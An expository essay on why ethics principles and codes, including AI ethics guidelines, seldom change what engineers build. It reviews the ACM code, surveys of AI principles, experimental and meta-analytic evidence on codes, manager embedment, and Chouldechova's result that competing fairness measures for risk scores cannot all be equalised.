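# Why ethics principles for technology often fail to change what engineers do

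## What technology-ethics principles are and what they are meant to do

Technology-ethics principles are general statements of values such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Companies, professional bodies and governments publish them to guide the people who design and use technology. Engineering and computing societies wrote such values into codes of conduct during the twentieth century, and after 2016 hundreds of organisations issued similar statements about artificial intelligence. Critics argue that these documents rarely change what engineers build. Defenders reply that principles also educate professionals, focus public debate and provide a basis for future laws.

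### Principles, codes, company rules and laws

Principles, codes, company rules and laws differ in how precisely they describe an act and in what happens to someone who ignores them. All four cover the collection of user data, which makes it a useful example.

A principle such as "respect privacy" names a value but not a specific act. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether a weather app should store each user's location history. She can agree that privacy matters and still not know whether to store the data.

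A code of ethics is a formal document in which a company or professional body sets out how its members should act. One of the best known is from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. Under the heading "Respect privacy" in its current code, the ACM (2018) says professionals should collect only the minimum personal information necessary, define how long they will keep it, and not reuse it for another purpose without consent. This guidance helps the engineer by prompting her to ask whether the forecast needs the history at all. She still has to decide what "necessary" covers, and the ACM warns that the code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

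A company rule is narrower than an ethics principle. For example, a company might require teams to delete location data after 24 hours unless the privacy reviewer has approved a longer period in writing. Anyone with access to the database could check whether a team complied, and the company could discipline people who did not.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly requires companies to process only the personal data necessary for their stated purpose, and regulators can fine those that fail to comply. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* reports that Don Gotterbarn, who co-chaired the ACM's ethics committee, said the ACM code's privacy provisions intentionally track the GDPR. The law is hardly more precise than the code on this point, but it adds enforcement, which means checking whether people followed a principle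 or rule and attaching a consequence when they did not.

Writers on governance distinguish "hard law", meaning legislation and regulation, from "soft law", which the OECD's *Soft law 2.0* defines as programmes that set expectations governments cannot directly enforce. Published principles and professional codes are soft law.

### From engineering codes to AI principles

Organisations were publishing codes of ethics as early as 1913, according to *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). In computing, the ACM's archive begins with guidelines from 1966, followed by a code in 1972 and new versions in 1992 and 2018.

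According to the ACM's ethics committee in *Making a Positive Impact* (Communications of the ACM), the 1992 revision of the society's code replaced rules that tied members to particular technologies with broad aspirations, because the rules might become outdated. The code's main purpose also shifted from monitoring members' behaviour to educating them. These changes made the code more durable, but less precise and less suited to policing members. The ACM (1992) described the code's 24 imperatives as "statements of personal responsibility".

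By the time the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) revised its code of ethics in 2018, computers were running pacemakers and helping to decide whom the authorities audited. The ACM's ethics committee noted in Communications of the ACM that many software developers had less individual control than before over what a project would do. The emphasis on the individual remained, however. In her foreword to the new code, the society's president, Cherri Pancake, called assuring society of ethical conduct "the personal responsibility of every professional in our industry". The code describes the obligation as both individual and collective, and asks for extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. Older engineering bodies have also kept revising their codes. In April 2026 the UK-based Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) added guidance on using AI with integrity and accountability.

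AI principles appeared much faster. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, collected 200 documents and found that 129 dated from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. They offer several scandals as a possible explanation for the surge but did not test it. In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly labelled Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent for political advertising. Growing investment in AI could also explain the surge.

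### What the surveys of principles found

In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, the figure that later writers most often repeat. Of these, 88% were released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had a document of its own in the sample.

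Larger counts soon followed. Haas and Gießler (2020) reported in *In the realm of paper tigers* that the campaigning and research group AlgorithmWatch had compiled more than 160 guidelines by April 2020. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University reported the largest total, 634 soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. That total includes strategies, technical standards, partnerships and certification schemes. Only 158 of the programmes were sets of principles, and 23 were professional guidelines or codes of conduct, so most of the difference between this total and the earlier count of 84 comes from what the researchers chose to count.

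The same few values recur in every sample. Besides the survey by Jobin and colleagues, Corrêa and colleagues summarise two smaller ones. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff analysed 22 major guidelines in *The ethics of AI ethics* (2020), and Jessica Fjeld and colleagues read 36 documents for a survey from the same year.

| Share of documents mentioning | Jobin and colleagues (84) | Hagendorff (22) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) |
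|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 68% | 94% |
| Justice or fairness | 81% | 77% | 100% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 77% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 77% | 97% |

Avoiding harm, which some documents list as safety or reliability, is nearly as common. Other values are rare. Sustainability appears in 14 of the 84 documents sampled, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

Although the documents largely use the same words for their principles, Jobin and colleagues found substantial differences in how they interpret each principle, why they treat it as important and whom it concerns. Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions of fairness as an example. The Internet Society, a non-profit, connects fairness with AI that gives everyone social and economic opportunities, whereas a New Zealand industry forum asks that AI systems not cause unjust harm. A company could meet the forum's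 definition without doing anything to provide those opportunities.

Almost none of these documents bind anyone. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the 200 documents in their sample as containing non-binding guidance and 4.5% as proposing binding rules (a document could do both). Even among government documents, fewer than a fifth proposed binding rules. Only 2% of the sample offered practical tools for applying a principle.

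Estimates of enforcement vary with the definition. Haas and Gießler found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of the 160-odd guidelines they examined, or about 6%. Gutierrez and Marchant report that about 30% of the 634 programmes they examined publicly mention some mechanism of enforcement or implementation. Their category is much broader and includes internal committees, indicators and staff procedures, which don't have to carry a penalty.

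These counts mostly cover documents from before 2020, and AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting entries to its inventory in April 2024 because it was short of money. A more recent sample is small but similar. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) covers 13 documents that international and European bodies published between January 2018 and August 2025, of which only the EU's AI Act is a regulation.

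Companies may also have shifted from talking about "ethics" to talking about "safety". Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16. In the 2024 articles alone, "safe" and its variants occurred 687 times. Searching only for documents with "ethics" in the title would now miss much of what an AI company publicly commits to.

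### What the documents are for

Ethics codes have several purposes besides changing engineers' decisions. The ACM wants its code to help professionals spot the likely effects of their systems, tell the public what to expect of professionals, and show newcomers what their peers expect. The code is also a basis for remedying violations. McNamara and colleagues note from earlier research that a code can help an employer clarify what management regards as ethical, train staff, give them a reason to decline unethical work, and make the organisation look ethical.

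Many AI principles are aimed mainly at legislators or other organisations. The OECD's *Soft law 2.0* reports that about 82% of the programmes in the Arizona State database were meant to influence outsiders as well as the body that issued them. Google's AI principles and Deutsche Telekom's guidelines are among the other 18%, since both companies wrote them as norms for their own employees. A declaration by an international body might therefore succeed even if no programmer reads it, provided that a parliament later takes up its terms.

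Something like that has happened in Europe, where an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019 and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The sequence alone does not prove that the guidelines shaped the Act. Mittelstadt (2019), a prominent critic of AI principles, doubts in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that principles will do for AI development what they have done for medicine. But he writes that they can focus public debate, and that a principled approach could count as successful if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties to users.

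### From a principle to a changed product

When principles are meant to change engineering, several things have to happen before they affect a product. In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest divided ethical action into four components: noticing that a situation raises an ethical issue, judging what would be right, intending to put that ahead of competing goals, and acting. Researchers usually present these as stages, but Rest did not think people always go through them in order.

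A principle can fail at any of these. The weather-app engineer may treat the request for location history as a routine database change and never notice a privacy issue. If she does notice, she may be unable to judge it because the marketing team insists that the data are necessary. She may decide that the collection is excessive but still put Friday's release first. Or she may refuse, and her manager may give the task to a colleague. A written principle could plausibly help her notice and judge the issue, but it is less clear how it would help with the deadline or the manager.

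The stages also matter for interpreting the evidence. In a vignette study, people read a short invented case and say what they would do. Their answers show a judgement or an intention, and researchers have to infer the other stages.

For the purposes of the critics' claim, engineering behaviour changes only when the product or its release changes. For example, a team might drop a location-history feature, replace a dataset gathered without consent, or delay a launch until data deletion works. An ethics course or a completed review form may lead to such a change but does not count as one. The principles must also have caused the change, since a team might drop the same feature to save on storage. Outsiders will probably miss some successes, because companies have little reason to announce features they decided not to build.

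### The critics' claim

Hagendorff asked whether ethical guidelines affect decisions in AI and machine learning, and answered, "No, most often not." Six years later, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports little evidence that the frameworks change how people design AI systems, but it cites Hagendorff and Mittelstadt for this and includes no new measurement of engineers' behaviour. The surveys of principles cannot settle the question either, because the researchers read documents and did not observe engineers at work.

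The claim is easier to test if it is split into four mechanisms. One is abstraction. A word such as "fairness" allows so many courses of action that an engineer can accept it and still build almost anything. If abstraction is the main problem, more specific guidance should help.

Lack of enforcement is a separate complaint, and clearer wording would not fix it. An engineer or company may fully understand what a principle requires and still ignore it, because nobody checks whether they follow it and there are no consequences for breaking it.

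Critics also object that principles place the duty on the individual engineer, when much of the harm comes from incentives, markets, laws or the division of work rather than one person's wrongdoing. A large project may involve so many contributors that none seems responsible for the outcome, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The critics' objection applies more to professional codes than to AI principles as a whole. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues examined, only three were specifically for developers or designers, though another 24 were for the issuing body's own members, employees or similar groups.

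The last mechanism is absorption, in which a company takes up ethics in a form that fits its existing goals without changing them. Wilfley and colleagues cite interview research describing companies that appoint "ethics owners", employees whose job is to bring ethical concerns into company decisions, and then confine them to managing a process. Absorption can happen among people who sincerely want better products. Ethics washing is the more cynical case, where a company uses ethical language or ethics bodies mainly to improve its reputation or avoid regulation.

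## Whether codes of ethics change decisions: the experiments and surveys

All four mechanisms are meant to explain why principles fail to change decisions, so it matters whether they do fail, and by how much. The best evidence comes from codes of ethics, which researchers were studying long before companies wrote AI principles. In experiments, researchers give a code to some people and not others, then compare the two groups' decisions. In surveys, they ask employees whether their company has a code and how people there behave.

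### An experiment with the ACM code

McNamara and colleagues tested whether the ACM's code changes what software developers say they would do. They adapted an experiment by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard (1998), who gave business students short cases about company life and found that a corporate code had no significant effect on the students' answers.

The researchers first looked for realistic cases by interviewing colleagues in software engineering about ethical decisions they had made. This did not work well, and the researchers concluded that people might not remember such decisions or want to discuss them face to face. They then turned to Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and sorted 82 posts about ethics into six topics, including user data, code quality and honesty to customers. From these posts and Cleek and Leonard's cases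 they assembled 21 vignettes, tried them on nine graduate students and kept 11. They favoured vignettes on which the students disagreed, because people don't need a code of ethics to answer easy questions.

The participants were 63 students on a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers randomly assigned about half to read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and received a link to the full text. For each vignette, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

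The researchers found no significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. One vignette, modelled on a legal dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving car technology, asked whether the developer would copy data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 41 (84%) chose to stay at the office, as did 47 of the 56 (84%) who did not see it. More than 90% of students chose to stay whether or not they saw the code, which left little room for it to improve their answers.

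Some participants may not have read the code. The researchers checked this for the students by recording who opened the full text and how long they stayed on the page. Only two students in the code group had neither opened the code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the company's description, and leaving them out did not change the results. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not track the professionals this way.

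The control group is a bigger complication. Because the researchers assigned people at random, they could have attributed a clear difference between the groups to the code. But both groups had read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general assurance. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, by the business ethics scholars Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), describes an older experiment with a sharper contrast. Hegarty and Sims (1979) asked 165 business students to decide whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Students who had a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour behaved more ethically than those whose letter did not mention ethics. A brief signal from the employer may produce most of the effect, and the 2018 experiment may have given this signal to everyone.

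One comparison in the 2018 experiment produced a significant difference, but it did not involve the code. After the vignettes, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars reduced their pollution only when they detected an official test. None of these 19 had said they would write software to evade a test, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. If knowing about the scandal made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 13 times in 1,000 (p = .013).

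McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they saw how their own choices resembled cases in the news. This is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow news about corporate scandals may already be more cautious or more interested in ethics. The professionals' answers can't show whether knowing about the scandal made a difference, since only one of them mentioned it. On the same vignette, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the ACM code chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

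### How small an effect the experiment could detect

A non-significant result may mean that the code had no effect, or that the study had too few participants to detect one. To tell these apart, researchers calculate the study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and they usually aim for 80%. They often express effect size as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

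For two groups of *n₁* and *n₂* people and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately:

*d* = 2.8 × √(1/*n₁* + 1/*n₂*)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (from the 5% threshold) and 0.84 (from the 80% target). The formula gives a *d* of about 0.55 for the groups of 49 and 56 professionals, and about 0.71 for the groups of 29 and 34 students. To detect a *d* of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, the experiment would have needed about 390 people in each group.

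If half the people without a code would choose a particular action, a *d* of 0.55 means that about 76% would choose it with a code, and a *d* of 0.2 means that about 60% would. The experiment could therefore have detected a code that changed the decisions of a quarter of the professionals, but it would probably have missed one that changed the decisions of a tenth. If the true effect was 0.2, a test on this many professionals had only about a 17% chance of reaching significance.

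Even these figures are slightly generous, because McNamara and colleagues tested each vignette separately. Running 11 tests creates a fair chance of at least one false positive, so they applied a correction that demands stronger evidence. On one vignette about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (71%) chose the first option, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not (50%). Taken alone, this difference would have a p-value of roughly 0.02, but the correction requires the strongest of the 11 results to fall below about 0.005 if no other result is close.

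A single score for each person across all 11 vignettes might have been more sensitive, because quirks of individual cases would partly cancel out. But to compute it, the researchers would have had to decide which answer to each vignette was the ethical one. Their tests didn't require this, because they only checked whether the two groups answered differently.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that reading the ACM code once does not have a large effect, but only weak evidence against a small one. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results. Critics who cite the experiment as proof that codes do nothing overstate what it shows.

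### Combining the studies of company codes

A meta-analysis can get around the problem of small samples by combining the results of many studies and giving more weight to the more precise ones. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009), a doctoral dissertation in criminology, is a meta-analysis of research on company codes. Schell-Busey searched ten databases for studies from before 2004 and included 36. Most compared people at companies that had a code with people at companies that did not, and a few covered only top managers' support for ethics.

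Her averages are small but mostly positive. A positive *d* in the table means more ethical answers or behaviour, and an interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect.

| Comparison | Average *d* | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a code: individuals' judgements | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.37 | 11 |
| Having a code: individuals' intentions | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.55 | 5 |
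| Having a code: individuals' behaviour | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 8 |
| Having a code: behaviour within the company | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.31 | 10 |
| Enforcing the code: individuals' judgements | 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.42 | 4 |
| Enforcing the code: individuals' intentions | 0.38 | −0.003 to 0.76 | 3 |

The figure for individual behaviour, 0.20, is the most relevant here. The experiment with the ACM code would usually have missed an effect of that size, so the two results are compatible.

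However, the average mixes strong and weak studies. About three quarters of the 36 were questionnaires in which people reported whether their company had a code, so the companies with codes may have differed from the others in other ways. For individual behaviour, the four estimates from questionnaires averaged 0.18. The three from laboratory experiments averaged 0.11, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.32. Because that interval includes zero, the better-designed studies do not rule out that codes have no effect on behaviour.

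For judgements the pattern was reversed, with an average of 0.49 in the three studies that assigned people at random and 0.08 in the eight that did not. In terms of Rest's four components, a code may change what people consider right more easily than what they do. But with only three randomised studies on each outcome, chance could explain much of the contrast.

The effect of a code may also vary between people. Susan Harrington (1996) studied information systems employees and asked about acts such as breaking into computer systems, writing viruses and sabotaging a competitor's security. According to McNamara and colleagues, she found that codes had little effect overall and that an employee's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. Schell-Busey adds that generic codes did affect the ethical judgements of employees who tended to deny responsibility. Harrington attributed this to codes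 making responsibility clearer and removing some excuses. If so, an average across all employees would hide a useful effect on the people who most need a code.

The meta-analysis offers only weak support for the idea that enforcement makes a code much more effective. Both estimates for individuals are positive, but neither is statistically significant. Schell-Busey found a significant correlation of 0.14 between enforcement and behaviour inside companies, but it is based on two questionnaires in which employees rated how far their company enforced its code. The estimates are too imprecise to show that enforcement is useless. The one for intentions is compatible with anything from no effect to a large one.

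Missing studies could also have distorted the averages. Journals tend to prefer significant results. Schell-Busey looked for unpublished work from before 2004 on whether codes are effective, but found none. She calculated that eight undiscovered studies that found no effect would cut the average for individual behaviour from 0.20 to 0.10.

Schell-Busey also excluded 12 studies because they concerned professional codes. This limitation is especially important for technology because the ACM's code is a professional code. It could well have less influence than a company's code, since the ACM does not pay or promote the developers who read it. The experiment with developers falls somewhere between the two, because it presented the ACM code as the foundation of an employer's culture.

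### Why reviews of the same research disagree

Kaptein and Schwartz sorted 79 empirical studies of business codes by their conclusions. Of these, 35% found a significant positive effect, 16% a weak positive relationship, 33% no significant relationship and 14% mixed results. One study found that codes might do harm. The categories overlap slightly, since one study by Marilynn Mathews appears in three of them.

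This tally could mean that codes work about half the time, or that they always have a small effect, which large studies would detect and many small ones would miss. A tally also gives a survey of a few dozen students the same weight as one of several hundred employees. It is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, although it is evidence against a large and reliable one.

The tally is more useful for showing how the choice of method affects the answer. Kaptein and Schwartz report that 61% of the studies relied on people's perceptions of what happens in practice. Questionnaires gave more positive results than other methods, especially those in which managers assessed codes directly. In a 1980 survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their own company's code. Studies of students gave more negative results. Kaptein and Schwartz suggest this is because many of these studies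 test decisions made immediately after reading a code, which is a crude test of how a code might influence someone over several years. The same objection applies to the experiment with the ACM code.

Only four of the 79 studies used more or less objective data, such as legal actions or records of misconduct. In one of the most elaborate, Mathews (1987) compared the codes of 485 US manufacturers with the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. She found that codes had a slight but not significant effect on illegal behaviour. At Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, Kaptein and a colleague found that damage to company vehicles fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. This is a rare measurement of behaviour before and after a code, but the airport may have changed other things during those months.

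In a later meta-analysis, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) combined more than 30 years of research on what influences unethical choices, including codes and other characteristics of the organisation, the individual and the moral issue. They concluded that these choices have many causes at once and that researchers should study the different kinds together. They were surprised to find that several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted unethical intentions. Vignette studies may therefore understate some influences, because people answering a questionnaire at leisure do not face the pressure or temptation they would at work.

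### Codes that managers act on

Managers are one source of that pressure. Kaptein and Schwartz describe an experiment by Ford and colleagues (1982) in which participants imagined that their boss had made a serious error in a report. The boss's figures showed a large profit, but the correct ones showed the project only breaking even. The boss asked them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Some participants read that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth, and others read that it had no provision for such a case. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%.

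Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not really effective. Kaptein and Schwartz object that the experiment showed only that a manager has more influence than a code. Even if they are right, a code will achieve little when a manager works against it. That leaves open what happens when managers support the code.

Kaptein (2009), who had helped more than 40 companies develop codes as a director at KPMG Integrity, examined this question in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*. He sent questionnaires to 3,075 working Americans, whom a database firm had selected to represent organisations with more than 200 employees. Of the 2,390 who replied, 71% said their organisation had a code.

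Kaptein measured misconduct by asking respondents how often in the past 12 months they had seen colleagues or managers do things such as make false promises to customers, sexually harass someone or offer improper gifts. He asked about other people because respondents are often reluctant to admit their own misconduct. The average answer was 1.4 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), so most respondents had seen little misconduct.

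He also asked about embedment, the degree to which managers act on a code themselves and respond when people break it. Respondents rated senior managers and the local managers in their own business unit on six statements: that they were good role models, set reasonable performance goals, knew how people in the organisation behaved, were approachable with bad news, would never authorise misconduct to meet a business goal, and would respond appropriately if they learned of misconduct.

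Kaptein then added factors to a statistical model in steps and recorded how much more of the variance in observed misconduct each step explained. Explained variance is the share of the differences between respondents' answers that the model accounts for, ranging from 0% if the factors don't help predict who reported more misconduct to 100% if they predict it perfectly.

| Factors added at each step | Total variance explained |
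|---|---|
| Age, gender, place of work and position | 0.5% |
| Whether the organisation has a code | 2.4% |
| How often the organisation communicates about the code | 5.1% |
| How accessible, clear and useful that communication is | 16.0% |
| How many issues the code covers | 17.7% |
| Embedment by senior and local managers | 30.9% |

Knowing that an organisation had a code therefore added only about two percentage points, while embedment, added as the last step, contributed 13. The simple correlations, which can run from −1 to 1, follow the same pattern. A negative value here means that people who reported more of the factor had seen less misconduct. The correlation was −0.15 for the existence of a code, −0.47 for embedment by senior managers and −0.52 for embedment by local managers. The coefficient for local managers in the full model was also more than twice the one for senior managers.

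The increases in the table depend partly on the order in which Kaptein entered the factors, because the factors overlap. Respondents who found the communication about the code useful also tended to say that the code covered many issues and that managers supported it. The number of issues added less than two points when Kaptein entered it after communication, but more than ten when he entered it directly after the existence of a code. The table therefore doesn't show what a company ought to do first.

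Kaptein also looked separately at employees whose ratings of their senior and local managers were both in the lowest quarter for embedment. In this group, misconduct had no significant link with the existence of a code, its breadth or the communication about it. This agrees with his view that employees will treat even a well-written code as useless if managers ignore it. The result could also reflect the smaller number of respondents, which makes weak links harder to detect.

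In the full model, the link between codes and misconduct reversed, and having a code was associated with slightly more observed misconduct. Kaptein suggests that codes may make employees better at noticing misconduct, and also that companies may adopt codes because they already have a problem. But his analysis is unclear. He writes that he excluded people without a code when he examined communication, content and embedment. That should have removed more than a quarter of the sample, yet the number of people in the models stays the same at every step. If everyone left in the model had a code, he could not have estimated the effect of having one. The reversal is too uncertain to support a claim that codes do harm.

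### Why one questionnaire cannot prove cause

The survey is consistent with the idea that companies can reduce misconduct by getting managers to act on their codes of ethics. It can't establish this, because the same people described both their managers and the misconduct at the same time.

An employee who dislikes her supervisor may rate him as a poor role model and also remember more misconduct in her unit. A contented colleague may do the opposite. Across thousands of respondents, these differences in mood and loyalty would produce a correlation between embedment and misconduct even if managers did not influence anyone's conduct.

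Causation could also run the other way. An employee who discovers that colleagues have been lying to customers has good reason to doubt that her managers know what is going on. Kaptein acknowledges this possibility but considers it unlikely. The two measures also partly overlap, because the questions about misconduct covered managers as well as employees. A respondent who has seen her own manager break the rules will report misconduct and probably also disagree that managers are good role models.

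A third factor might produce both answers. Organisations with secure finances and modest sales targets may find it easier to set reasonable goals, and their staff may have less reason to cheat. In that case, telling managers to talk more about the code would achieve little if the targets stayed the same. Several of the six statements describe good management in general, so a manager could score well on them without reading the code.

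Experiments can rule out most of these explanations, but the few available are less encouraging. Schell-Busey analysed surveys of top managers' support for ethics separately from vignette experiments that varied this support at random. Across five surveys, greater support had a correlation of 0.23 with better behaviour in the company. In the vignettes, which came from two samples studied by the criminologist Sally Simpson (2002), the average effect of support on people's judgements and intentions was almost zero (*d* = 0.02 and 0.01).

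Schell-Busey attributes the difference to measurement. The vignettes treated support as either present or absent, whereas real managers support a code to varying degrees. That may be right, because a sentence about an imaginary executive is a weak substitute for years of working under a real one. Alternatively, the surveys may exaggerate managers' influence for the reasons above. Two samples from one researcher are not enough to decide between these explanations.

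A better study could follow several companies over time and measure the relevant factors before and after each introduces a code, as Kaptein and Schwartz recommend. Researchers could also ask one group of employees about managers and take the figures on misconduct from another group or from company records. Ideally, a company would train randomly chosen managers to act on the code and then compare their units with the rest.

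### How large the effect probably is

Company codes have an average effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, according to the best available estimate, although the laboratory experiments don't rule out an effect of zero. A company could reasonably consider a short document worthwhile for changing up to about a tenth of decisions, while critics can point out that most decisions would stay the same.

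There is less evidence on professional codes such as the ACM's. The experiment with developers tested only the effect of reading the code once, so we can infer little from it about developers who have studied a code for several years or who work with colleagues who take it seriously.

Codes of ethics probably have a larger effect where managers act on them, since managers set the targets and decide what happens to people who object. We don't know how much larger, because the figures for the difference come from questionnaires.

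These estimates also concern a different kind of decision from those AI principles are meant to influence. Most of the surveys and experiments on company codes cover acts widely recognised as wrong, such as paying kickbacks, deceiving customers or stealing from an employer. Only 3% of the respondents in Kaptein's survey worked in research and development, and none of his examples of misconduct concerned the design of a product. An employee who offers a bribe usually knows the code forbids it, whereas the weather-app engineer may not know what her code requires.

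## Why a principle does not tell an engineer what to build

A principle such as "respect privacy" can't affect what the weather app does with users' location histories until the engineer or a colleague decides what privacy means for this product, how a computer could measure it, and what the company will give up for it. Reasonable people can answer each question differently.

### From a value to a line of code

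If the engineer interprets privacy as secrecy, she would encrypt the histories and limit which employees can read them. If she interprets it as control, she would let users see and delete their own records. If she thinks it means collecting as little as possible, she would not store the histories at all. Munn (2022) points out in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that scholars have never agreed on a definition of privacy, and that even the most influential accounts treat it as a collection of different interests.

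Suppose an engineer decides to collect as little location data as possible. She has to turn that goal into a measurable rule that a computer can follow, such as deleting records after 24 hours or rounding each location to the nearest kilometre. Neither number follows from the principle. A record from the past 24 hours still reveals where someone slept last night. Rounding protects a city resident who shares a square kilometre with thousands of people much better than a farmer who lives alone in one.

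She also has to weigh privacy against other values. Her team could use the stored histories to check whether the app gives worse forecasts to people in poorer neighbourhoods. Deleting the histories protects privacy but makes unfairness harder to detect. Engineers often face both this kind of conflict between principles and the difficulty of putting even one principle into technical form, a distinction Munn takes from the researcher Krijger.

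Mittelstadt argues that each of these decisions needs its own justification. Everyone at the company may agree that privacy matters, but that agreement does not justify choosing a 24-hour limit over a 48-hour one.

Doctors also work with broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' autonomy. According to Mittelstadt, they seldom reason directly from these principles when treating patients. They rely on hospital policies and on precedents from similar cases, which ethics committees and professional boards have developed and revised over decades. AI development lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice, which he considers one of four important differences from medicine. Researchers have devised ways of bringing values into technology design, but when he wrote in 2019 they had mostly tried them in universities. These methods also govern the design process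 more than the result, so a team can consult the right people about privacy and still have no way of telling how far the finished app respects it.

### Three ways to make a risk score fair

Computer scientists have defined fairness mathematically in several ways, and some of the definitions conflict. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that journalists criticised for wrongly labelling Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

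Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, and that the second helps to explain the first. Her argument uses four quantities, which researchers calculate separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of people in the group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
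- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program labels high risk.

More precisely, the last rate is a share of the non-reoffenders only, not of the whole group. The four quantities are related by an identity, an equation that is always true:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

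If a fraction *p* of the group reoffends, the program correctly labels *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group as high risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV) / PPV incorrect ones, so the program wrongly labels *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV of the group. Dividing this by 1 − *p*, the fraction who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a program scores 1,000 people in group A, half of whom reoffend, and 1,000 in group B, a fifth of whom do. In both groups, 80% of the people it labels high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.8), and it misses 40% of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.4). In group A, it labels 300 of the 500 reoffenders high risk. For those 300 to be 80% of its high-risk labels, it must also label 75 of the 500 non-reoffenders high risk, or 15%. In group B, it correctly labels 120 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly labels 30 of the 800 others, or 3.75%. A person who doesn't reoffend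 is therefore four times as likely to be labelled high risk in group A as in group B.

The developers can equalise any two of the three measures, but the third will then differ. The table gives one example of each option, calculated from the identity.

| Measures made equal | PPV in A and B | FNR in A and B | FPR in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 80% and 80% | 40% and 40% | 15% and 3.75% |
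| FNR and FPR | 80% and 50% | 40% and 40% | 15% and 15% |
| PPV and FPR | 80% and 80% | 85% and 40% | 3.75% and 3.75% |

All three options have drawbacks. Equalising the two error rates in this way would mean wrongly labelling 90 more people in group B as high risk without identifying any more reoffenders, and a high-risk label there would be no more reliable than a coin toss. Equalising the PPV and the false positive rate would mean missing 425 of the 500 reoffenders in group A, instead of 200. More accurate predictions would reduce these drawbacks. But as long as the base rates differ and the program wrongly labels some people as high risk, it can't equalise all three measures, and an engineer told to "be fair" still has to choose which one to give up.

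Chouldechova used the records of 6,150 defendants whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. If the positive predictive value and the false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the difference in reoffending would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

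The best measure depends on what happens to people with high scores. When a judge uses the score to set a sentence, a false positive can mean a harsher penalty for someone who would not have reoffended. US federal courts use another instrument, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to help reduce people's risk of reoffending, so a high score may bring someone support. Chouldechova also cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. Whoever sets the cutoff for "high risk" is implicitly choosing a ratio between those two costs.

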